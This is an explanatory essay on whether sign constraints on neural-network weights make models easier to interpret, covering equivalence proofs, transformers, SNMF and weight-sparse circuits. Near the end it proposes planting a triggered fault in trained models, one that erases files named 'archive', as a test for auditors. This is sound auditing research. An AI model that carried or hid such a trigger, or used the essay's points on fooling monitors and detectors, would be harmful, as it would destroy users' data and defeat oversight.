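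The halving is an average over random patterns. Legenstein and Maass (2008), in *On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons*, instead studied the VC dimension, which is the largest number of patterns, chosen as favorably as possible, that a perceptron can divide into two classes in every possible way. For a perceptron with n inputs, fixing the signs lowers the VC dimension only from n + 1 to n.

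Less convenient patterns can greatly reduce the number of possible assignments. If ten patterns can be ordered so that no input decreases from one pattern to the next, a perceptron with nonnegative weights can switch class only once along that order, and only from negative to positive. It can therefore produce 11 assignments, while an unconstrained perceptron can produce all 1,024 if the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. When Legenstein and Maass drew n random patterns with n nonnegative inputs, the share of sets that allowed every assignment shrank exponentially as n grew. Sets of patterns with many zeros were more likely to allow every assignment.

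They also found that nonnegative weights are no restriction if the inputs in every pattern add up to the same total T. Adding a constant c to every weight raises every pattern's weighted sum by cT, and raising the threshold by cT cancels the effect. For example, if T is 1, the weights are 2 and −3, and the threshold is 0, the perceptron accepts (1, 0) and rejects (0, 1). Adding 3 gives weights of 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, and the perceptron still classifies both patterns the same way.

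Complemented inputs always meet this condition, because x and 1 − x add up to 1. If a perceptron receives both values for each of n inputs, they add up to n for every pattern.

A nonnegative perceptron that stores as much as it can may at least be easier to interpret. Legenstein and Maass cite Brunel and colleagues' calculation that more than half of its weights are exactly zero.

A Hopfield network, which is made of such units, stores patterns and recovers them from damaged versions. *High performance associative memory models and sign constraints* reports experiments in which fixing the signs of the weights roughly halved the number of patterns the network could store, made training take much longer and reduced the amount of damage from which the network could recover a pattern.

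### Splitting each unit in two

With enough units, column-style Dale networks can compute any function that an unconstrained ReLU network can. Any ReLU network can be converted by replacing each hidden unit with two copies that have the same activation. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones. If the original unit had a weight of −3 to a unit in the next layer, the negative copy now has that weight, so the next unit's total input is unchanged. The new network computes the same function with at most twice as many units in each hidden layer.

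The inputs need the same treatment if they have outgoing weights of both signs. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes XOR, but each input excites one hidden unit and inhibits the other. With an excitatory and an inhibitory copy of each nonnegative input, marked E and I, the hidden units become

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ᴱ − x₂ᴵ), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ᴱ − x₁ᴵ)

Other researchers have used related constructions. In resistor circuits, conductances act as weights and can't be negative. *A universal approximation theorem for nonlinear resistive networks* (2023) solves this by pairing units that carry opposite voltages, so a positive connection from the reversed unit acts as a negative weight. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) converts threshold networks to and from a form in which each unit's outgoing weights share one sign, with a slight increase in size.

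*Approximating nonlinear functions with latent boundaries in low-rank excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for models of neurons that communicate in brief pulses. Coupling an excitatory group to an inhibitory one lets the network compute the difference of two convex functions. Any continuous function with a bounded second derivative is such a difference, so the coupled network doesn't have the limits that each group has alone. The Dale network for XOR also subtracts one convex function from another.

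Splitting the units does not make the network easier to interpret. If the original network computed 50 − 49 + 0.5, the new one does too, with the 49 coming from an inhibitory copy. A unit that responded to four unrelated concepts becomes two units that each respond to all four. Yet the network now looks orderly by several measures. Every unit has a Dale index of 1, and at least half of the possible connections are missing between two hidden layers whose units have all been split.

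### Moving subtraction to the inputs

Nonnegative-weight networks need a different method. Suppose that a threshold unit's output h, which is 0 or 1, has an outgoing weight of −3. We can rewrite its contribution as

−3h = 3(1 − h) − 3

We add the −3 to the bias, which leaves 1 − h with a positive weight. Another threshold unit can compute 1 − h if we reverse the signs of the original unit's weights and adjust its threshold, so that it is on exactly when the original is off. Some of the reversed weights may be negative, so we repeat the step one layer further back. When we reach the inputs, the network needs 1 − x for some of them. The finished network has at most two units for each original hidden unit.

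An ordinary threshold network might compute XOR by taking the output of a unit for "at least one input is 1" and subtracting the output of a unit for "both inputs are 1". The rewriting replaces the subtracted unit with one for "at least one input is 0", adds the two units' outputs and subtracts a bias of 1.

This rewriting also closes the exponential gap for the Tardos function on ordinary graphs. If a network with nonnegative weights receives an extra input for every missing connection, it needs to be at most twice as large as the unrestricted network. The large lower bound holds only without those inputs.

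Kirtas, Passalis and colleagues (2023), in *Non-negative isomorphic neural networks for photonic neuromorphic accelerators*, developed a version for chips that compute with light, whose intensity can't be negative. For an activation x between 0 and a, they replace each negative weight w with its size:

wx = |w|(a − x) − a|w|

They then shift the activation function so that the biases can be nonnegative as well. Unlike the threshold construction, this one uses the complement a − x of activations in every layer, which the hardware has to supply. The rewritten networks were as accurate as the originals, including one that recognized 98.8 per cent of MNIST digits.

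The weights in these networks are nonnegative, but monotonicity no longer guarantees much that is useful. An auditor can still treat x₁, x₂ and their complements as four separate inputs and bound the XOR network's output by setting all four to 0 and then all four to 1. This gives bounds of 0 and 2, but the output never actually exceeds 1. The upper bound is too high because x₁ and 1 − x₁ can't both be 1. The output can also fall as x₁ rises.

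In a malware detector, the equivalent would be an input that is 1 when a file lacks some harmless string. An attacker could change it to 0 by adding the string, just as attackers could lower the EMBER features that are proportions by adding other text. Checking the signs of the weights is therefore useless unless the auditor also checks how each input responds to changes in the real world.

### Letting softmax subtract

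A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, which gives class k the probability

e^(sₖ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

where sₖ is its score. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

Each class has its own row of weights in the last layer. Adding the same vector v to every row changes every score by the same amount, v·h, where h is the feature vector, so the probabilities stay the same. If the numbers in v are large enough, all the weights become nonnegative. For example, suppose the rows for classes A and B are (1, −2) and (−1, 3). Adding (1, 2) to both gives (2, 0) and (0, 5). When both features are 1, the scores change from −1 and 2 to 2 and 5, and B still leads by 3.

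The shift needs no extra units, but it shows that reading nonnegative terms as shares of a total can mislead. Adding (50, 2) instead gives rows of (51, 0) and (49, 5), with scores of 51 and 54. The first feature now supplies 49 of the 54 points for B, or 91 per cent, although it favours A. An explanation that listed the largest contributions to B would therefore include a feature that counted against B.

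With softmax, a network with nonnegative weights in every layer can even compute XOR. It can give "yes" a score of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and "no" a score of 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ½. The "yes" and "no" scores are then 0 and ½ when both inputs are 0, 1 and ½ when one input is 1, and 2 and 2½ when both are 1, so the right answer always has the higher score. The subtraction that XOR requires happens when softmax compares the two scores. *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All* proves more broadly that circuits whose only inhibition is the strongest unit suppressing the others can match multilayer networks with weights of both signs. The inhibitory connections in these circuits can stay fixed while the excitatory ones learn.

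A nonnegative network with softmax can also fit any labels, including random ones. For any set of distinct examples, we can choose positive input weights that give each example a different weighted sum. Threshold units then switch on one after another as this sum rises, and an output layer with weights of both signs can turn their outputs into any sequence of labels. The shift makes these output weights nonnegative.

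Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, argue that nonnegative weights make a network easier to interpret. Fleshman and colleagues credit them with also proving that a nonnegative network trained with softmax can be transformed into an equivalent unconstrained one. That statement is trivial, since unconstrained training could already produce a nonnegative network. The converse, that an unconstrained network can be transformed into an equivalent nonnegative one, matters more, and the shift establishes it only for the output layer. In a hidden layer, adding v to every row would raise all the units' totals by the same amount, which can change a ReLU's output. Layer normalization removes that amount by subtracting the average, so the shift also works in hidden layers that normalize their totals before applying the activation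 function.

Fleshman and colleagues stopped using softmax in their image classifiers partly because of this equivalence. They gave each class a separate yes-or-no output, so competition between classes could not undo the constraint.

### Does training find the disguised networks?

An unreadable network can satisfy these constraints exactly, so they can't guarantee readability. They can help only if training under them tends to find networks that are more readable than the rewritten ones. Defenders of sign constraints can reply that this is plausible. To reproduce a split unit, for example, training would have to give two units the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing weights neatly between them, and ordinary training doesn't reward that.

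Kirtas and colleagues report that networks trained directly with nonnegative weights are less accurate than ordinary ones, even though equivalent nonnegative networks exist. They blame difficulties in training, which is some evidence that training misses the equivalent networks. But those networks use complements, which directly trained networks usually lack. In the paper's introductory example, a nonnegative classifier fails because no nonnegative weights on the original two inputs can separate the classes, so better training would not have helped. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show how often training overlooks an available solution.

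Fleshman and colleagues first trained image classifiers normally with softmax, then retrained the last layers with nonnegative weights, and found that the classifiers lost little accuracy. Training with the constraint from the start often gave lower accuracy. The starting point seems to matter, which fits the idea that constrained training has trouble finding good solutions by itself. However, the more accurate method begins with an ordinary network, whose features may be as hard to interpret as usual.

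The poor results of column-style Dale networks are similarly ambiguous, because such a network may need up to twice as many units to match an ordinary one. Training is not the obstacle for a single perceptron, since Amit, Wong and Campbell proved in 1989 that a version of the usual learning rule finds suitable weights with the required signs whenever they exist.

Even if training never found a disguised copy of an ordinary network, it could find a different network that is just as hard to read. Elhage and colleagues' best network with nonnegative hidden activations learned to represent ten features with five neurons, using overlapping pairs of neurons for the features. Lower accuracy isn't evidence of readability either, since a less accurate network can be just as confusing.

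Auditors can look for the disguises. In a Dale network, an excitatory and an inhibitory unit whose activations match on every input may be a single ordinary unit split in two. Auditors can recognize complements because their activations always add up to the same number. In a softmax layer, subtracting each feature's smallest weight from its weights to all the classes removes any unnecessary shift, but leaves a zero where the original weight may have been negative.

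The rewritten networks would also make a good control in experiments with people. Researchers could split the units of an ordinary network to make a Dale network, train another Dale network from scratch to the same accuracy, and ask people to predict how each would behave with one unit switched off. If people did no better with the network trained from scratch, its sign constraint would not have helped them.

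## Could sign constraints be used in large language models?

Most of the sign-constrained networks discussed so far are small and classify images or files or carry out laboratory tasks. Current large language models are transformers, which have a more complicated structure. Some parts of a transformer already contain no negative numbers, but other parts need negative numbers to work.

### Signs inside a transformer

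A transformer splits text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the start of the token's residual stream, which runs through the whole model. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. If r is the stream for one token, a layer makes two additions:

r ← r + O Σⱼ aⱼVnⱼ

r ← r + W₂φ(W₁n)

Here n is a rescaled ("normalized") copy of r, and nⱼ is the copy for token j. The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from the text so far. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network with one hidden layer and activation function φ. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

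The attention weights aⱼ come from a softmax, so they are never negative and add up to 1, and a reader can treat each one as a share of the head's attention. But V and O can contain negative weights, so a token with a large share may raise or lower an output's score. Suppose a head gives "love" a weight of 0.7, and V and O turn that token into a change of −2 in the score for "love". The head then lowers the score by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The head in GPT-2 Small that discourages repetition has this kind of effect.

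If every layer could only make nonnegative additions, no layer could cancel what an earlier layer had added. But the model would still not be monotone, because raising an input could lower an output even if no weight were negative. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to two tokens with values of 4 and 1, so its output is 2.5. If raising an input increases only the second token's attention score, the weights might become 0.2 and 0.8, and the output would fall to 1.6.

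Normalization causes the same problem, even in models that don't use layer normalization. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the square root of its average squared entry but doesn't subtract the average. This keeps every sign, but raising one entry can still lower another. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13) and (6, 4) into about (1.18, 0.78), so the second entry falls when the first one rises.

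A monotone transformer would therefore need different attention and normalization. Its guarantee would also be of little use for text, because tokens have no natural order. Designers could still use a monotone network after the language model. For example, a monitor could combine several detectors of dangerous content so that a stronger signal from any detector never lowers the alarm. This constraint would not ensure that the detectors work.

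### Nonnegative features and Dale-type rules

The most practical place for nonnegative features is the hidden layer of each MLP. OPT and other models with ReLUs already have them. Many recent models use gated layers instead, which multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry:

h = (Wx) × σ(Vx)

*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) compared several choices of σ in four-layer transformers trained on simple children's stories. The final loss, which measures prediction error, was 1.902 with a ReLU, 1.904 with the popular SwiGLU and 1.906 with GELU. These differences are tiny, and the models were too small to write coherent stories. On pictures of clothing, the ReLU version was less accurate, at 84.2 per cent compared with about 86.8 per cent for SwiGLU and GELU.

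A ReLU in the gate also doesn't make the features nonnegative, because the value it multiplies, Wx, can still be negative. For example, a gate of 2 times a value of −3 gives −6. To get nonnegative features, a designer would have to apply a ReLU to both factors or to their product.

Dale's principle is harder to apply. If all the weights from an MLP neuron to the residual stream are positive, the neuron seems to be excitatory, but the stream's entries, called channels, can be negative. As with tanh units, we can reverse the sign of one channel in a model with RMSNorm, and of every weight that writes to it or reads from it, without changing the outputs. The neuron then has outgoing weights of both signs, so calling a neuron excitatory means something only if the channels it writes to can't be negative.

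A transformer could replace each signed channel in its residual stream with two nonnegative ones and use a small circuit to subtract one from the other, but the stream would need twice as many channels. Abel and Ullman's on-off pairs suggest this design, though they tested the pairs on images, not in transformers.

Enforcing the signs during training takes little compute. The recurrent spiking model in *Parallelized Hierarchical Connectome* (2026) resets weights that have the wrong sign, which takes one comparison per weight, and it can still use fast matrix multiplication on graphics chips.

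Nobody appears to have published a large language model trained under Dale's principle or with only nonnegative weights. The closest attempt to constrain a language model during pretraining is Semi-Nonnegative GPT.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes another related design, a language model whose neurons have sparse, positive activations. The model keeps a table of connection strengths that change as it reads. Its developers found connections that strengthened when a sentence mentioned a currency, in both English and French. They compared 50 sentences about European currencies with 50 about European politics and reported a correlation of 0.86, which means that a random currency sentence would give such a connection a higher value than a random politics sentence about 93 per cent of the time. But they had searched for connections that could separate these kinds of sentences, so the result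 doesn't show how many other connections have a clear meaning. They attribute the selectivity to sparsity, not to the absence of negative activations.

### Constraining the analysis instead of the model

An auditor can also apply a sign constraint to a finished model's activations. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) to do this:

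A ≈ ZY

Each column of A lists the activations of one MLP layer's neurons for one token. Each column of Z is a feature, meaning a group of weighted neurons, and Y lists how much of each feature every token contains. Y has to be nonnegative, but Z can contain negative weights because the activations in A are often negative. The method keeps only the largest 1 per cent of entries in each feature, or 5 per cent for the small model GPT-2.

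The researchers fitted 100 to 400 features to just 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 concepts. GPT-4o-mini then described each feature based on the text that activated it most, and wrote five new sentences that matched the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to the matching sentences. The features did about as well as those from large, publicly available sparse autoencoders, and better than those from small ones trained on the same 200 sentences.

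In the steering test, the language models continued the words "I think that" while the researchers amplified a feature. They generated eight continuations at each of seven strengths in both directions, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and only the best combination of strength and direction counted. SNMF beat the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from those for sentences about a concept.

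This is good evidence that the features affect what the model writes. But in later layers, each feature's description came from the tokens whose scores it directly raised or lowered, so steering was likely to confirm the description. The researchers described features this way for all the methods, so this probably doesn't explain SNMF's lead. Sparse autoencoders may do better with other settings, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines at steering.

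The nonnegativity constraint in SNMF does not make the features unique. If a token contains amounts y₁ and y₂ of features z₁ and z₂, then

z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ = z₁(y₁ + y₂) + (z₂ − z₁)y₂

The new amounts, y₁ + y₂ and y₂, are also nonnegative. The new feature z₂ − z₁ is allowed because features can contain negative numbers. Ordinary NMF often rules out such changes, but in SNMF only the sparsity of the features can do so. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that different random starting points may lead to different answers, and they tested at most 400 features.

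The analysis of weekdays shows that GPT-2 Large relies on subtraction, picking out a day partly by suppressing the others. The features for the seven days shared a core group of neurons, and amplifying this group raised the scores of all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered those of the other days by 0.1 to 1.2. Across all seven days, amplifying one day's own neurons lowered another day's score in 40 of the 42 possible pairings.

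SNMF takes little compute and doesn't affect the model's performance. But it doesn't simplify the model's computation, so an auditor learns about a summary of the activations.

Ordinary neurons may be easier to work with than this summary suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons give about as sparse a description of a model's behaviour as sparse autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. This method needs no extra training, so a constrained model has to be considerably easier to interpret than an ordinary one to justify any loss of performance.

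### Removing most of the weights

Another way to design a more readable model is to limit how many connections it has. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the rest of the model's activations frozen at their averages. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

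The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The second neuron is a signed feature whose positive and negative values represent opposites. With nonnegative activations, the model would need a separate neuron for each kind of mark.

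Another circuit determines whether the model closes one or two square brackets at the end of a list. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore make mistakes on long nested lists, and the complete model did, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

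None of the studies of sign constraints described here used a circuit to predict an unknown failure.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to ensure that features interact sparsely, but comes at "a terrible cost". Gao and colleagues do not expect such models to match the ability of the best ordinary ones.

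The researchers therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other kind of quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest building sparse models only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception.

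### Small circuits can mislead

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on children's stories and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search algorithm could also find circuits that the model did not use. Drori ran it on a meaningless task that the model had never learned, which was to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The algorithm still found a circuit with about 30 nodes and more than 95 per cent accuracy.

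In another test, a model had to complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her". The search used only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still assigned an average probability of 81 per cent to the right word. Many of the circuits assigned it almost none, so they were using the wrong rule.

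These results cast doubt on the search algorithm, not on sparse training. A sign constraint wouldn't solve the problem, because a search can also pick a misleading subset of nonnegative units. Researchers should test any circuit on inputs they didn't use to find it, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists.

### Describing one weight at a time

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether people could understand single weights, using a method that doesn't depend on circuits (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*). They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules describing those places, and the researchers kept the best. For one weight, the best rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

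They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75 per cent of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else instead undid no more than 25 per cent. Rules that applied to more than half of the text didn't count. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed, first on the text used to write the rules and then reliably across ten new samples.

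| Model | Original text | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Part of the difference is probably due to each weight in a sparse model contributing more to the model's output. Few weights in the ordinary models had a large effect on their own, and the test isn't a reliable way to explain a weight whose removal has little effect.

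Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the test. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of these weights may have a simple role that the rules cannot express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### A language model built from an objective

CRATE is a "white-box" transformer, meaning that its designers derived each layer as one step towards a stated mathematical goal. The goal is to compress the data into a few low-dimensional groups while keeping most activations at zero. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) adapted CRATE from images to text and built versions with 1 to 12 layers.

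CRATE is relevant here because it combines sparsity with nonnegativity. In the original design, the second half of each layer replaces the MLP with

z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(z − Dz) − ηλ)

D is a table of learned patterns, and z − Dz is the part of z that those patterns do not reproduce. The layer adds a correction for this error, then subtracts a threshold, ηλ. If the threshold is 0.2 and the corrected entries are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.5, the results are 0.3, 0 and 0. The threshold removes the small entry, and the nonnegativity constraint removes the negative one. The designers added this constraint to help separate different kinds of variation in the data.

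Bai and Ma measured how well descriptions written by a language model matched the activations of CRATE's neurons. The match scores were up to 103 per cent higher than those of similar GPT-2 models. An auditor could study these neurons directly, without the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces when it rebuilds activations.

The improvement can't be credited to the sign constraint, because CRATE differs from GPT-2 in several ways. For example, each of its attention heads uses one matrix where GPT-2 uses three. A better comparison would change only CRATE's ReLU, replacing it with a threshold that shrinks both positive and negative values toward zero, so that −0.5 might become −0.3. If the neurons were just as easy to describe, sparsity would be enough without the sign constraint.

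### Sparse weights with readable signs

Sparse weights keep sums short, but the terms can still cancel. Nonnegative weights prevent cancellation without limiting the number of terms. A model could have both constraints, since they address different problems.

The combination could also supply some of what the test of single weights leaves out. If a weight's input is never negative, a negative weight can only lower the total it feeds into. Someone who knows when the weight matters could then tell the direction of its effect from its sign. This doesn't work in the models of Gao and colleagues, which keep the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones.

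Keeping only the largest positive activations would be a small change to the code. No published transformer seems to combine this with sparse weights and one sign per unit. Such a model would need extra neurons, each with its own connections, for opposites such as the two quotation marks. Its circuits might then have more parts, even if each part were easier to read.

### An experiment with planted faults

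Researchers could test whether sign constraints help by training four kinds of small transformer on the same Python code: ordinary and sparse, each with and without the constraint. In the constrained models, activations would be nonnegative, each unit's outgoing weights would all have the same sign, and pairs of channels in the residual stream would represent signed amounts. Each kind would need several training runs because results often vary with the random starting point.

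Researchers should train all four kinds with the same amount of computing power to measure how much the constraint reduces performance. They should also compare versions with equal loss, for example by stopping the better models early. Otherwise a constrained model might seem easier to interpret only because it had learned less, or harder to interpret only because it had learned badly.

The researchers would then plant a fault in most of the models by altering some training data. For instance, a model might open a file for writing instead of reading whenever the file's name contained "archive", which would erase the file. They would check that the fault appeared equally often in every kind of model. The other models would have no planted fault, so that the researchers could measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

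Auditors would have a fixed amount of time and no examples of the fault. They would have to do three things:

- say what triggers the fault, if there is one
- predict the model's output on new inputs
- repair the model without damaging its other abilities

One group should test only the model's behaviour, because some faults are easy to find without looking inside. Another should use SNMF or sparse autoencoders on the unconstrained models, since these alternatives take fewer resources.

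Complete blinding is impossible because anyone who inspects the weights can see their signs. But the auditors don't need to know what the experiment is testing or which faults exist, and the people who score their answers don't need to know which model each answer is about.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose auditors find 40 per cent of the faults in unconstrained models and 60 per cent in constrained ones. Researchers would need about 95 audits of each kind of model, or 380 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need more if audits of the same model gave similar results. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. At that pace, human auditors alone would need more than a year of combined work.

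AI auditors could do most of the audits if people repeated enough of them to check that humans and AIs find the same models easier to audit. The unconstrained sparse models would be a convenient starting point because Gao and colleagues have published the weights and code.
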